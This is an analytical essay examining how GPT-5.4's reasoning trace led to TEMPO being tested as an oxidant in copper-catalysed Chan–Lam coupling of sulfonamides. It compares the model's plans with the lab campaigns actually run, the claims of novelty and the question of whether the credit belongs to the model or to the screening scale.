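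TEMPO had its largest role in the eighth plan, which tested four ligands with and without it. By then GPT-5.4 had found an older Chan–Lam reaction that used copper acetate and TEMPO, which it took as a sign that the combination was feasible. It planned to compare TEMPO with benzoquinone in the follow-up. If both improved the reaction, that would suggest the copper was recovering too slowly. If benzoquinone helped and TEMPO hurt, TEMPO was probably capturing radicals that the reaction needed.

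TEMPO is missing from the ninth plan, the last of the phase. GPT-5.4 explained that a broad test of ligands or "radical-mediator" additives would overlap with its earlier work on ligands. It did not name TEMPO there, but TEMPO was the radical mediator in the previous plan, so GPT-5.4 probably removed it for this reason.

Before the third phase, the chemists asked GPT-5.4 to keep the "backbone structure" of the plan and "polish small design choices". This settled the hypothesis and left only the experimental design open. The ninth plan's position in the trace suggests that it is the version the chemists read. If so, they chose the question about oxidants from a proposal that did not include TEMPO.

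The first plan of the third phase used the same six oxidants as before. GPT-5.4 then noted that hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and persulfate all served as harsh oxidants to contrast with the mild ones. It dropped hydrogen peroxide, which releases gas and can react with the solvent, and Oxone, which adds a lot of salt. Tert-butyl hydroperoxide (TBHP), another peroxide, and TEMPO took their places.

TEMPO entered the final plan as an adjustment to the list of oxidants, after people and the system had settled every choice broader than the experimental design. GPT-5.4 also gave it a smaller dose than the other oxidants, 20 mol% (one molecule for every five of sulfonamide) instead of one equivalent, with air present. That is too little to restore the copper many times by itself. TEMPO would have to pass the electrons on to oxygen and then react again, as it does in the oxidation of alcohols.

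The evidence suggests that TEMPO came from the system, although GPT-5.4 did not treat it as an especially good idea. The full prompts are unpublished, so a chemist could have suggested TEMPO in a steering prompt, but the order of events makes this unlikely. If a chemist had suggested it before the third phase, it should have appeared in that phase's first plan, which did not include it. An earlier suggestion, before the second phase, would probably have put TEMPO in more than one condition in ten, and GPT-5.4 would hardly have dropped it by the end of that phase.

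### Did GPT-5.4 expect TEMPO to work?

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that GPT-5.4 "suggested that mild oxidants, including TEMPO, could improve the reaction". This fairly summarizes GPT-5.4's view of mild oxidants in general, since it predicted that NMO or benzoquinone would help. For TEMPO, the statement is accurate but incomplete, because GPT-5.4 wrote that TEMPO might either improve the reaction by helping air to restore the copper or slow it down by capturing radicals or disabling the catalyst. Near the end of the third phase, GPT-5.4 still regarded TEMPO as "only a probe".

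Piotr Byrski went further when he told Buntz that GPT-5.4's hypothesis was that "TEMPO-like mild oxidants will help with yield and side products". The trace has no such confident prediction about TEMPO. GPT-5.4 expected a good mild oxidant to produce fewer side products than TBHP or persulfate, but not fewer than air alone. It mentioned that TEMPO might reduce side products, but only if TEMPO also slowed the reaction. The laboratory later found fewer side products and a higher yield, a combination that GPT-5.4 had not predicted.

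In the preprint, Rzymkowski and colleagues explain that TEMPO "was selected among others as a promising candidate" because it is mild, stable and known to affect copper. This is a good chemical reason to test TEMPO, and GPT-5.4 had read about the same copper chemistry. But it is simpler than the reasoning in the trace, where TEMPO was included partly because its effect was uncertain.

Jastrzębski's account matches the trace most closely. He wrote that the system was "initially doubtful" about TEMPO and saw it as a way to gain understanding. He thinks it would probably have given TEMPO a low priority, and missed the discovery, if it could have run fewer experiments. The trace supports him, because GPT-5.4 left TEMPO out of two consecutive plans even with ten conditions available. Byrski also gave XYZ the correct order of events, saying that the agent proposed several approaches, including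 some that chemists would consider unlikely, and that TEMPO then stood out in the experiments.

These differences affect how much of the discovery GPT-5.4 chose and how much came from the experimental results. GPT-5.4 chose to investigate oxidants and included TEMPO among the substances to try, but it did not single out TEMPO as the most likely to work best. A human chemist who included a long shot in a screen and saw it come first would get credit for including it, but not for predicting the outcome.

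### The final plan

GPT-5.4's last plan kept the 500 pairs and the ten conditions. One of those conditions used TEMPO, so TEMPO was in 500 of the 5,000 reactions in the first round.

| Copper (mol%) | Base | Oxidant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,6-lutidine | Air | Reference with plenty of copper and an organic base |
| 20 | Caesium fluoride | Air | Reference with plenty of copper and the same base as the other tests |
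| 1 | Caesium fluoride | Air | Starting point for judging each oxidant |
| 1 | Caesium fluoride | NMO, benzoquinone or Selectfluor (three conditions) | Can an oxidant restore copper cleanly? |
| 1 | Caesium fluoride | TBHP or ammonium persulfate (two conditions) | How much damage do harsher oxidants do? |
| 1 | Caesium fluoride | TEMPO and air | Does TEMPO help to restore copper, or does it capture radicals? |
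| 2 | Caesium fluoride | Air | Would a little more copper do just as well? |

Seven of the ten conditions thus used 1 mol% copper. A 1 mM solution contains 1 nanomole per microlitre, so a well holding 50 µL with 20 mM sulfonamide contains 1,000 nanomoles of sulfonamide. The robot adds 2.5 µL of a 4 mM copper solution, which contains 10 nanomoles of copper, or 1% of the sulfonamide amount. For the condition with 2 mol%, the robot adds the same volume of an 8 mM solution.

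The question in the plan was whether the reoxidation of copper limits the reaction when there is little copper. The low loading was essential to this question because at 1 mol%, each copper atom has to make 100 molecules of product, compared with five at 20 mol%, so it needs an oxidant to restore it about 20 times as often. A delay that hardly matters at the higher loading could stall the reaction at the lower one.

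GPT-5.4 had some evidence that an oxidant might help. In an electrochemical version of Chan–Lam coupling, Walker and colleagues had found that an additive that quickly restores copper improves the reaction compared with air. But sulfonamides could also fail for reasons that an oxidant would do little about: they may be weak partners, the carbon group may move too slowly from boron to copper, or something may bind the copper and disable it.

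Comparing conditions was meant to distinguish such cases. In this invented example, three pairs give the same weak product signal in air at 1 mol% copper.

| Condition | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mol% copper, air | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 mol% copper, NMO | 30 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 mol% copper, air | 18 | 20 | 11 |

For pair A, the oxidant helps more than doubling the copper, which suggests that the copper was being reoxidized too slowly. Pair B improves with more copper but not with the oxidant. Pair C improves with neither, so its slow step is probably elsewhere, such as the transfer of the carbon group. Real results could be less clear. If reoxidation is slow, doubling the copper should also help, because more copper atoms are being reoxidized at the same time. If a pair improved equally in both tests, they would not show whether slow reoxidation was the cause.

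A higher signal alone was not enough to count as success, so GPT-5.4 also proposed measuring double coupling, biaryl, phenol, and boronic acid that had lost its boron. In one comparison, Gandhi and colleagues had found that extra oxygen slightly increased the product but also increased double coupling, so faster oxidation could improve the yield but make the reaction less selective.

Much of the work in the third phase went into keeping the comparisons fair. The oxidants came dissolved in either water or DMSO, a common laboratory solvent, so adding one would also change the solvent mixture. GPT-5.4 reserved a second small volume in each well for the other solvent, which kept the ratio of DMSO to water nearly constant. At the end of each reaction, one chemical would bind the copper and another would destroy any leftover oxidant, to keep the mixture from reacting further before analysis.

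The second round would again test 300 selected pairs under 16 conditions. Nine of the conditions combined three copper loadings, from 0.25 to 1 mol%, with three oxidants (air, the best mild oxidant and the best harsh one). Four repeated some of these tests in a mixture with propylene carbonate, the slow-evaporating solvent from the first phase. Two used more caesium fluoride or another solvent to check whether the transfer from boron was the slow step. The last halved the dose of the mild oxidant to see whether air could complete the oxidation.

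GPT-5.4 had earlier described the aim of this phase as a "pair-specific mechanistic map rather than a universal oxidant ranking". The chemists had set a different aim in March, which was to find a better reaction for manufacturing. The map could have helped with that indirectly by showing what to fix. But finding that no oxidant helped would have disappointed a process chemist, even though it would have usefully answered GPT-5.4's question.

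The laboratory did not follow the plan exactly. The supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues lists at least 10 mol% copper and a full equivalent of TEMPO in the first round. The chemists ruled out DMSO as a solvent because, according to OpenAI, they feared it would react with the stronger oxidants. GPT-5.4 had identified part of this problem, but it responded by removing hydrogen peroxide and keeping DMSO.

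## The laboratory work: what was run and what it showed

Maria AI turned GPT-5.4's proposal into grids of reactions, which ran in Maria Lab in Dziekanów Leśny, near Warsaw. The laboratory uses a commercial pipetting robot and 96-well plastic plates. People prepared the reagents and consumables and, in OpenAI's words, "assisted with basic laboratory operations".

Each well held about 29 µL of liquid. The robot added the sulfonamide and the boronic acid, then the solvent, the copper and any oxidant. Mineral bases such as potassium carbonate went in as coated beads. These bases absorb water from the air, so the first additions took place in a box filled with argon. The team then sealed each plate with foil in ordinary air, so even the "no oxidant" wells contained some oxygen. They shook the plates for 18 hours, nearly all at 60 °C, then added caffeine to each mixture as a standard for measuring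 the product, and EDTA to bind the copper.

### How Maria estimated the yields

A well that converted all its sulfonamide would contain roughly a tenth of a milligram of product. Nobody could purify and weigh that thousands of times, so the laboratory estimated yields from the light that each mixture absorbed. An instrument separates the mixture into its components, records a peak for each one as it absorbs light, and identifies it by mass. A larger peak means more of a substance, but some molecules absorb light more strongly than others. The usual calculation corrects for this:

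yield = (A_product / A_caffeine) × (k_caffeine / k_product) × (n_caffeine / n_sulfonamide).

Here A is the area of a peak, k is how strongly the substance absorbs, and n is the amount added to the well. Each well received a quarter as much caffeine as sulfonamide. If the product's peak has twice the area of caffeine's and the two absorb equally, the yield is 2 × 1 × 0.25, or 50%. If the product absorbs twice as strongly as caffeine, the same peak gives a yield of 25%.

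Chemists normally measure k on a pure sample. That would have required making and purifying each of the many products first, so Maria's software predicts the absorption from quantum-mechanical calculations instead. Commercial software could not handle such varied products accurately, according to Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025), and the company trained its own models to label the peaks and estimate yields.

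Rzymkowski and colleagues offer to share their methods for predicting absorption and estimating yields only in confidence, so outsiders cannot check the absolute yields. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because an error in k for one product affects its yields equally with and without TEMPO and leaves their ratio unchanged. The hit rate is more sensitive to such errors. If the software halves a product's yields, a true yield of 50% appears as 25% and misses the 30% threshold.

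The team checked the most important reactions, those with the best TEMPO recipe and their controls, by repeating the analysis with a slower separation, and the conclusions did not change. Piotr Byrski told Buntz that measured yields at this scale tend to be lower than those of larger reactions.

### What changed between the plan and the plates

The experiment had almost the same number of reactions as the last plan in the reasoning trace, but little else was the same.

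| | Last plan in the trace | First campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Boronic acids × sulfonamides | 50 × 10 (500 pairs) | 8 × 12 (96 pairs) |
| Sets of conditions | 10 | 53 |
| Reactions | 5,000 | 5,088 |
| Copper | 1 mol% in seven conditions, 2 mol% in one, 20 mol% in two | 10, 20 or 40 mol% |
| TEMPO | 20 mol%, in one condition | 1 equivalent, in six conditions |
| Added oxidants | 6 | 10 |
| Solvents | DMSO and water | DMA, usually with dioxane or diglyme, sometimes with water |
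| Base | Mostly caesium fluoride | Caesium fluoride, potassium carbonate or 2,6-lutidine |

Some of these changes have an explanation. OpenAI attributes the removal of DMSO to the chemists. DMA, another common laboratory solvent, was in every well because the substrates came dissolved in it. Rzymkowski and colleagues based their starting conditions on the results of Gandhi and colleagues, who had mostly used much more copper than GPT-5.4 proposed. The smaller set of substrates may have been chosen for convenience, since 96 pairs fill one plate exactly.

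The longer list of oxidants again included hydrogen peroxide and Oxone, which GPT-5.4 had removed. With DMSO gone, one objection to hydrogen peroxide no longer applied. The published procedure omits the planned chemical for destroying leftover oxidant, so a strong oxidant could have kept attacking the boronic acid before the analysis.

Nobody has explained the two changes that mattered most, the higher copper loading and the larger dose of TEMPO. OpenAI describes avoiding DMSO as the largest human correction, but raising the lowest copper loading from 1 to 10 mol% altered the experiment more than changing the solvent did. Maria AI may have raised the loading when it wrote the laboratory instructions. The final proposal may have differed from the last plan in the trace, or people may have raised the loading without OpenAI counting it as a correction.

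In the first campaign, the laboratory used five times as much TEMPO as the plan called for. Later results showed that the yield generally rises with the dose, so at the planned dose the effect might have been too small to attract attention. Jastrzębski credits the discovery to the huge number of experiments, but whoever or whatever raised the dose may have contributed as much.

### The first campaign: ten oxidants

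TEMPO was the only oxidant that clearly raised the mean yield. NMO and tert-butyl peroxide made little difference. The other seven lowered the yield substantially: benzoquinone, hydrogen peroxide, Selectfluor, Oxone, sodium percarbonate, ammonium persulfate and Dess–Martin periodinane.

GPT-5.4 had predicted that NMO or benzoquinone would help in reactions with no more than 1 mol% copper. The laboratory did not run reactions with that little copper, so the results do not strictly refute the prediction. But at 10 mol%, one of the two had almost no effect and the other made the reaction worse, while the additive GPT-5.4 had treated as a probe performed best.

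| Campaign and recipe | Mean estimated yield | Hit rate (yield above 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| First: 10 mol% copper, no added oxidant | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| First: 10 mol% copper, 1 equivalent of TEMPO | 19.6% | 26.6% |
| Second: 20 mol% copper, no added oxidant | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Second: 20 mol% copper, 2 equivalents of TEMPO | 25.2% | 37.5% |

The two recipes from the first campaign differ in more than TEMPO. The one with TEMPO used potassium carbonate in diglyme and DMA, and the control used caesium fluoride in dioxane and DMA. They differ because Rzymkowski and colleagues compared the best recipe at 10 mol% copper for each oxidant. They had also run the TEMPO recipe without TEMPO, and it did no better than the control they chose, so the mismatch should not have exaggerated TEMPO's advantage.

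A second comparison used the best copper loading for each oxidant. The best recipe without an added oxidant needed 40 mol% copper, and TEMPO with 10 mol% copper still performed better. This may be the most useful result of the first campaign for a manufacturer who has to remove copper from the product.

Strong oxidants often increased oxidative deboronation, a side reaction, while TEMPO reduced it. Rzymkowski and colleagues concluded that whether adding an oxidant improves the coupling depends on which oxidant is used.

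### The second campaign: more TEMPO

Maria sent the analysed data back to GPT-5.4, which reanalysed them and proposed a second campaign. TEMPO was in 42 of the 52 new conditions, compared with six of the 53 in the first campaign. The new conditions varied in TEMPO dose, copper, base, solvent and temperature. Testing them on 96 pairs again took 4,992 reactions, which brought the total for both campaigns to 10,080. The team had run out of two sulfonamides and one boronic acid, so it replaced them.

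The best recipe combined two equivalents of TEMPO with 20 mol% copper. Its control differed only in lacking TEMPO, which makes the comparison cleaner than the first campaign's. With TEMPO, 36 pairs had an estimated yield above 30%, up from 15 without it. The other 60 pairs did not exceed 30%, and the mean of 25% is low for anyone who wants to use the reaction without further adjustment.

These figures come from only 192 of the 10,080 reactions, half with TEMPO and half without. The recipe was also the best of dozens, and the best of many noisy results tends to be partly lucky. But luck in one condition is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the mean yield generally rose with the dose of TEMPO at most copper loadings. Adding more copper without TEMPO also raised the yield, but much less.

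At 20 mol% copper, the mean estimated yield of deboronation products fell from 37.3% without TEMPO to 30.2% with two equivalents. The coupling of two boronic acids with each other stayed between 2.2% and 5.9%. Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that TEMPO may work by protecting the boronic acid, and they call for more research on the mechanism. The figures would also fit an explanation in which TEMPO speeds up the Chan–Lam coupling, leaving less boronic acid to decompose even if TEMPO did not protect it. Measuring how fast boronic acid decomposes with TEMPO but without a sulfonamide would help distinguish these explanations.

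Each coupling leaves the copper with two surplus electrons, and a molecule of TEMPO can take up one. The two equivalents of TEMPO in the best recipe are therefore just enough to restore the copper for a full yield without air. The small dose that GPT-5.4 had planned would need oxygen to regenerate the TEMPO, but the best recipe may not.

Using two equivalents of TEMPO is a drawback in manufacturing. TEMPO and benzenesulfonamide have nearly the same molecular mass, so the reaction needs about twice as much TEMPO as benzenesulfonamide by weight. A partial remedy from the second campaign was 4-hydroxy-TEMPO (TEMPOL), a close relative that the plastics industry already uses on a large scale. At one equivalent, it performed about as well as TEMPO, with slightly more deboronation. TEMPOL also costs much less and dissolves better in water, so it is easier to wash out of the product.

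Two other related compounds, 4-oxo-TEMPO and 1,2,2,6,6-pentamethylpiperidine, did much worse. The pentamethylpiperidine has a similarly bulky ring but no unpaired electron, so the ring's bulk alone does not explain the effect.

The campaigns did not show whether TEMPO improves on the best existing method. The second campaign included a rough version of the recipe that Gandhi and colleagues recommended for larger reactions, with butanol instead of ethanol, but the published improvement was measured against potassium carbonate in diglyme and DMA. A chemist choosing between the two methods would need to run both on the same molecules.

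### Which molecules benefited

OpenAI reported improved yields for 88% of the boronic acids (seven of eight) and 83% of the sulfonamides (ten of twelve). Each molecule's yield is an average over all its partners, so some individual pairs could still have done worse. Rzymkowski and colleagues name one boronic acid and one sulfonamide that seemed to do slightly worse with TEMPO. OpenAI's percentage implies that a second sulfonamide also did not improve, though it may have stayed about level.

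The boronic acid that did not benefit has a basic nitrogen group, which may bind the copper and disable it. Another boronic acid with a basic nitrogen also coupled badly. A third has the same group as the first, but right beside the boron, and its mean yield rose to 21%. Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that the nitrogen in this position may hold the copper close to the bond it has to break.

TEMPO helped most with electron-poor boronic acids. GPT-5.4 had expected these to be difficult, but the trace contains no prediction that TEMPO would help them in particular.

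### Repeating the reactions by hand

Effects in tiny wells can disappear at a normal laboratory scale, so chemists repeated 14 pairs by hand, using over 500 times as much material and three times the concentration. They pierced each vial's cap with a needle to let air in. This removed the possible objection that TEMPO had helped in the screen only because the sealed wells ran short of oxygen.

For the first four pairs, which came from the screen, the chemists purified the products and used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to confirm their identity and measure the yields. This gives an independent check on Maria's confidential estimates.

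| Sulfonamide | Boronic acid | Yield with 40 mol% copper, no TEMPO | Yield with 10 mol% copper, 1 equivalent of TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bromobenzenesulfonamide | 2-fluoropyridin-4-yl | 10% | 33% |
| 4-nitrobenzenesulfonamide | 6-(trifluoromethyl)pyridin-3-yl | 27% | 59% |
| 4-bromo-3-fluorobenzenesulfonamide | phenyl | 49% | 42% |
| 5-bromothiophene-2-sulfonamide | 6-chloropyridin-3-yl | 36% | 99% |

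The two columns differ in copper as well as TEMPO, because the chemists used each method at the copper loading where it had done best in the first campaign. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing a recipe, and the TEMPO method gave the higher yield for three of the four pairs with a quarter of the copper. But it does not measure the effect of TEMPO alone, because nobody reported yields for these pairs with 10 mol% copper and no TEMPO. The team had also picked pairs that gave relatively high yields with TEMPO in the screen, so the four are not a random sample.

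The other ten tests fixed the first of these problems by using 20 mol% copper in both versions. They were also a better test of whether the effect extends to new molecules, because they included nine boronic acids that neither campaign had used. The chemists paired each acid with one of two sulfonamides. They compared the size of the product's peak with the standard's and did not report NMR yields.

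Adding TEMPO improved eight of the ten reactions, including all seven with electron-poor boronic acids. The gains ranged from about 1.6-fold to 18-fold, although the largest started from a very small amount of product. Of the three reactions with electron-rich boronic acids, one improved, one gave slightly less product and one gave about three quarters less.

Across both sets, yields improved for 11 of the 14 pairs and more than doubled for eight. Byrski told XYZ that average yields rose for 80% of the substrates and more than doubled for over half of them. The doubling comes from these 14 hand-run tests, whereas the mean yield in the screen rose by about half.

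For the second set, the preprint gives the dose of TEMPO as two equivalents, but the written procedure in the supporting information gives 35.2 milligrams, which is one equivalent. If the procedure is right, the chemists never tested the best recipe from the screen by hand.

### The question the results answered

The two campaigns used primary sulfonamides and tested oxidants, as GPT-5.4 had proposed, but they did not keep its focus on very low copper loadings. Its last plan was about whether air restores copper too slowly at 1 mol%, whereas the lowest loading in either campaign was 2.5 mol%. The best recipe used 20 mol%, as much as the method of Gandhi and colleagues that GPT-5.4 had set out to improve on.

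Rzymkowski and colleagues report that TEMPO remained beneficial at loadings from 2.5 to 10 mol%. It also passed the plan's test by helping more than extra copper did, though at higher loadings than planned. If slow recovery of the copper were the whole problem, other oxidants that can restore it should also have helped, but most made the reaction worse. They may have restored the copper while also destroying the boronic acid. The experiments cannot separate these effects because they measured what was in each well at the end, not how fast the copper recovered.

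The laboratory work showed that a large dose of TEMPO improves this coupling at ordinary copper loadings. This practical finding is closer to the manufacturing aim people set in March than to GPT-5.4's map of mechanisms, and it is the only claim that can fairly be called "lab-confirmed". All the confirmation came from the company that sells the system, which estimated yields for 96 pairs and tested 14 by hand. When OpenAI announced the result, no independent laboratory had reproduced it, and OpenAI acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether the method would work under manufacturing conditions.

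OpenAI used similar language about the other three proposals, though there is much less public evidence for them. It wrote that Maria Lab had "experimentally proven" OAI-M1-02 and OAI-M1-04 and disproven OAI-M1-01, and that analysis was continuing. Byrski was more cautious, telling XYZ that one of the four hypotheses still needed a few more data points before the company could be completely confident in it.

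## June and July 2026: was the finding new, and did the choice of problem produce it?

Patrick Lam and his co-workers tried TEMPO as an oxidant almost from the start of Chan–Lam chemistry. Rzymkowski and colleagues cite papers from 1998 and 2001 for this work. TEMPO worked better than oxygen only occasionally, and chemists settled on the oxygen in air. But Lam's team had tested few examples of each kind of coupling partner, so it could easily have missed a benefit limited to one kind.

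Chemists who later wanted a better oxidant than air mostly tried bulky organic peroxides. Rzymkowski and colleagues found only two later method papers that deliberately used TEMPO or a relative. In 2016 Bao and Tranmer used TEMPO with solid copper in a continuous-flow reactor. In 2025 Li, Han and Zhang used 4-hydroxy-TEMPO to join aminopyridines to boronic acids and form a new ring. The second campaign found this cheap relative to be a good substitute for TEMPO, but using it as an oxidant with boronic acids and copper was not new either.

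Jastrzębski points out that TEMPO was more familiar in Chan–Lam chemistry as a test for radicals. A chemist running that test looks for a drop in yield. They would take a modest rise only as a sign that radicals are unimportant, and might not follow it up.

Chemists also had other remedies for difficult couplings. Allan Watson's group, which developed the copper catalyst for closely related sulfonamides, reported in 2017 that boric acid helps when the boron partner is a pinacol ester. The ester releases pinacol, which ties up the copper. Boric acid traps the pinacol and speeds up the reoxidation of copper(I).

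GPT-5.4 had come across part of this history. In OpenAI's reasoning trace, it mentions an older Chan–Lam reaction with copper acetate and TEMPO, probably Lam's. Jastrzębski attributes the idea's novelty to "cross-pollination", meaning that the model connected TEMPO's use in neighbouring oxidation chemistry with its role as a radical probe. That fits the timing, since TEMPO appeared in the plans before any mention of the older reaction. But by the time GPT-5.4 wrote its final plan, it also had the older reaction as a direct precedent.

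### What the preprint added

Rzymkowski and colleagues present their study as the first broad test of TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling and the first report that it improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides compared with air alone. They also describe a previously unreported fall in oxidative deboronation.

The claim of a first broad test seems sound, since earlier work covered so few molecules. The claim about sulfonamides is less certain because one forgotten example would refute it. Piotr Byrski told Buntz that Molecule.one had searched thoroughly with tools such as SciFinder, a database of the chemical literature. Such a search can easily miss a test reported in one row of a table in an old paper. Probably nobody had recommended TEMPO for these couplings, but it is less certain that nobody had tried it.

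The fall in deboronation was measured, but its cause is still unknown. The preprint's list of contributions calls TEMPO's role "previously unreported", while its conclusion uses the weaker "previously underexplored". The weaker wording fits TEMPO's use as an oxidant, which Lam had reported decades earlier. Jastrzębski said chemists had not considered TEMPO "as a systematic way to increase the yield", which is fair only with the word "systematic".

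Chemists already knew the reaction, the difficult molecules and the additive. The combination was new, as was the evidence that it works on many molecules. Much useful work on reaction methods is new in this way, but it is a smaller step than discovering a reaction or a weakness nobody had noticed.

### What outside chemists made of it

According to OpenAI, four external experts reviewed the preprint. They are presumably the four chemists whom Rzymkowski and colleagues thank for comments: Tim Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński, Abigail Doyle and Patrick Lam. Lam and Doyle were especially well placed to spot a false claim of novelty, because Lam had tried TEMPO and Doyle's group had run the 3,904-reaction study of primary sulfonamides.

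The companies have not published the reviews, and they describe them differently. Jastrzębski wrote that the reviewers found the results "impactful and novel". OpenAI said the reviewers supported its view that the result was new and worth sharing. Byrski told Buntz that the work met "the novelty criteria for publication", a standard that thousands of ordinary chemistry papers meet every year. The companies shared the results with the reviewers on 4 June and announced them on 17 June, so the reviewers had at most 13 days, too little time to repeat much of the work.

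The only comment in the announcement is from Cernak, a medicinal chemist at the University of Michigan. He praised the "exceptionally mild conditions" and "nicely general substrate scope". The benefit extended to most of the molecules tested, although most pairs still gave low yields. Cernak credited the combination of AI and high-throughput experimentation, and did not discuss who chose the problem.

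Beside its interview with Byrski, the Polish news site XYZ printed a more enthusiastic comment from an expert, who compared the choice of TEMPO to Move 37, an unexpected move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both choices surprised specialists, but AlphaGo played Move 37 because it had calculated that the move was strong, while GPT-5.4 included TEMPO without having established whether it would help or harm the reaction.

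The project also attracted interest outside synthetic chemistry. A notice on the events website Luma advertised a discussion of the project in San Francisco between Jastrzębski, Le Cong of Stanford and Shane Lewin, a former vice-president for AI at the drug company GSK. The notice does not include Cong's or Lewin's assessment of the project.

OpenAI wrote in June that the stronger test would be whether independent laboratories could reproduce the result and whether chemists found it useful. In early December, Molecule.one's home page listed several talks about the project but no journal version of the preprint and no outside replication. Another laboratory may have used the method without publishing, so the page is only weak evidence about how widely chemists have adopted it.

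### Engineered serendipity

Jastrzębski attributes the system's TEMPO finding to "engineered serendipity". Maria Lab could run so many reactions in parallel that it had room to test even an idea GPT-5.4 doubted, and that idea then stood out in the data. The phrase also suits Molecule.one's marketing, which includes a drug discovery case study called *Engineering Serendipity*.

A little probability shows why parallel tests change which ideas are worth trying. If each of n additives has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is

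1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A chemist who could run only one test would pass over an additive with a 5% chance of working and choose one more likely to succeed. But ten such additives have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Jastrzębski argues more broadly that scientists have had to be conservative because experiments were scarce, and that cheap experiments would let them explore hundreds of plausible ideas at once.

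The trace partly supports this account, since GPT-5.4 left out TEMPO when it listed only six added oxidants, and the laboratory eventually tested ten. But the number of reactions did not determine the number of oxidants. The first campaign was almost the same size as GPT-5.4's last plan, but it could include more oxidants because it used 96 pairs of molecules instead of 500. A laboratory limited to 530 reactions could still have tested all 53 of the campaign's sets of conditions on ten pairs.

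Testing many pairs mattered because TEMPO's effect varies from one pair to the next. In one of the four hand-run couplings with NMR yields, the recipe with TEMPO gave a slightly lower yield than the recipe without it. A chemist who had tried only that pair might have given up on TEMPO. That may have happened in the early work by Lam's team, which had only a few examples to judge by.

### Does the credit belong to scale?

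If a wide screen found TEMPO, perhaps the system's choice of problem had little to do with the discovery. The argument has four premises:

1. GPT-5.4 did not expect TEMPO to be the best oxidant.
2. TEMPO stood out only because the laboratory compared many conditions on many molecules.
3. Credit for a discovery belongs to whatever made the difference between finding it and missing it.
4. The size of the screen made that difference, and the choice of problem did not.

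The trace supports the first premise. The second is true of how TEMPO's effect was found, but confirming the effect took far fewer reactions. In one set of tests run by hand, chemists compared ten pairs with and without TEMPO, 20 reactions in all, and eight pairs improved with it. If TEMPO made no difference and each pair was equally likely to improve or worsen, eight or more would improve about 5% of the time. A single chemist with a reason to try TEMPO on these molecules could have run those 20 reactions at any time since Lam's early papers.

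The third premise is reasonable, but it allows several things to share the credit, because a discovery can depend on all of them. The fourth is weak. Doyle's group had already run thousands of reactions on primary sulfonamides, varying the copper, the solvent and the base. They did not compare added oxidants, so their screen could not have found TEMPO, however large it was. Lam's team had used TEMPO but had too few examples. The Chan–Lam project combined the additive, the molecules and a large screen.

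The probability formula supports the same answer. If each of ten additives has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 1%. For additives drawn at random from a supplier's catalogue, the chance that each works would probably be closer to 0.1% than to 5%. Someone or something has to choose plausible candidates for a large screen, and GPT-5.4 did much of this when it proposed comparing oxidants and included TEMPO.

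Its choice of molecules probably helped as well. As a simplified example with invented rates, suppose a boronic acid can either couple, at a relative rate c, or decompose, at a relative rate d. The share that ends up in the product is c / (c + d). Without TEMPO, d is 1, and with TEMPO, it is 0.5.

| Partner | Coupling rate c | Share without TEMPO | Share with TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 | 90% | 95% |
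| Weak | 0.25 | 20% | 33% |

The strong partner gains five percentage points, which could disappear in the noise of a screen, while the weak partner gains 13, so this kind of improvement is easier to see with a weak partner. The figures are the same if TEMPO doubles the coupling rate instead of halving the losses, because only the ratio of c to d matters. GPT-5.4's first plan used ordinary amines, many of which couple well, so TEMPO might have looked unremarkable there. This is still a guess, because neither campaign included amines.

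Some of the credit also belongs to whoever or whatever changed GPT-5.4's last plan before the reactions ran. TEMPO, earlier an afterthought, has six sets of conditions in the tables from Rzymkowski and colleagues, while the other oxidants have four or five each. TEMPO's dose was larger because a rule in the preprint set a full equivalent for mild organic oxidants and half an equivalent for stronger ones.

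The objection refutes any claim that GPT-5.4 foresaw the result, but it is much weaker against the claim that GPT-5.4 chose a good question, because the screen could test only the question that the system and the chemists had posed.

### A comparison that would separate choice from scale

Running proposals from different sources on the same platform would test this directly. One set could come from GPT-5.4, a second from chemists given the same prompts and access to the literature, and a third from random combinations of molecules and additives. Maria Lab would run every proposal twice, once with a few hundred reactions and once with 5,000, and the people preparing the plates would not know where each proposal came from. Everyone would agree beforehand on how large an improvement counted as a success.

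With 20 proposals from each source, the results might look like these invented ones.

| Source of the proposals | Successes in small screens | Successes in large screens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 10 |
| Chemists | 4 | 10 |
| Random combinations | 0 | 1 |

In this case, larger screens would more than double the successes, but only for carefully chosen proposals, and GPT-5.4 would choose about as well as the chemists. If the random combinations also produced ten successes in the large screens, the choice of problem would hardly matter. If GPT-5.4's proposals produced ten and the chemists' produced four, the model would deserve more credit for its choices than the Chan–Lam project alone can justify.

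A much smaller experiment could test the effect of the choice of molecules alone. The laboratory would run 96 pairs made with ordinary amines, each with and without TEMPO, for a total of 192 reactions, less than 2% of Maria Lab's weekly capacity. If TEMPO helped the amines just as much, the switch to sulfonamides would not have been essential to the discovery. Neither company has reported either comparison for the Chan–Lam project.

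### The other three proposals

The closest available evidence of how well the system and the chemists chose is how the other proposals they sent to the laboratory turned out. OpenAI reported in June that two of these were supported and one was disproved, which makes three successes out of four when the TEMPO proposal is included.

Three successes out of only four are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. The companies also have not reported how often chemists' own proposals succeed on the same equipment, so the rate can't be compared with theirs. Even a high rate would reflect the combined judgment of GPT-5.4 and the chemists.

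In a later summary for XYZ, Byrski counted one hypothesis disproved, one confirmed and published, one undisclosed, and one that still needed more data. This summary is harder to score because he did not say which proposal each hypothesis came from. If the last two are OAI-M1-02 and OAI-M1-04, then one of the results that OpenAI had called "experimentally proven" was still awaiting final confirmation.

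The content of all three proposals appears to be unpublished. OpenAI did not describe their chemistry, and in early December no paper or post title on Molecule.one's home page identified them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how likely the proposals were to fail. A hypothesis that the solvent affects the yield would almost certainly pass, whereas a prediction that one particular solvent will double it could easily fail. OAI-M1-01 did fail, which is a mildly good sign because it suggests that the selection was not limited to safe proposals.

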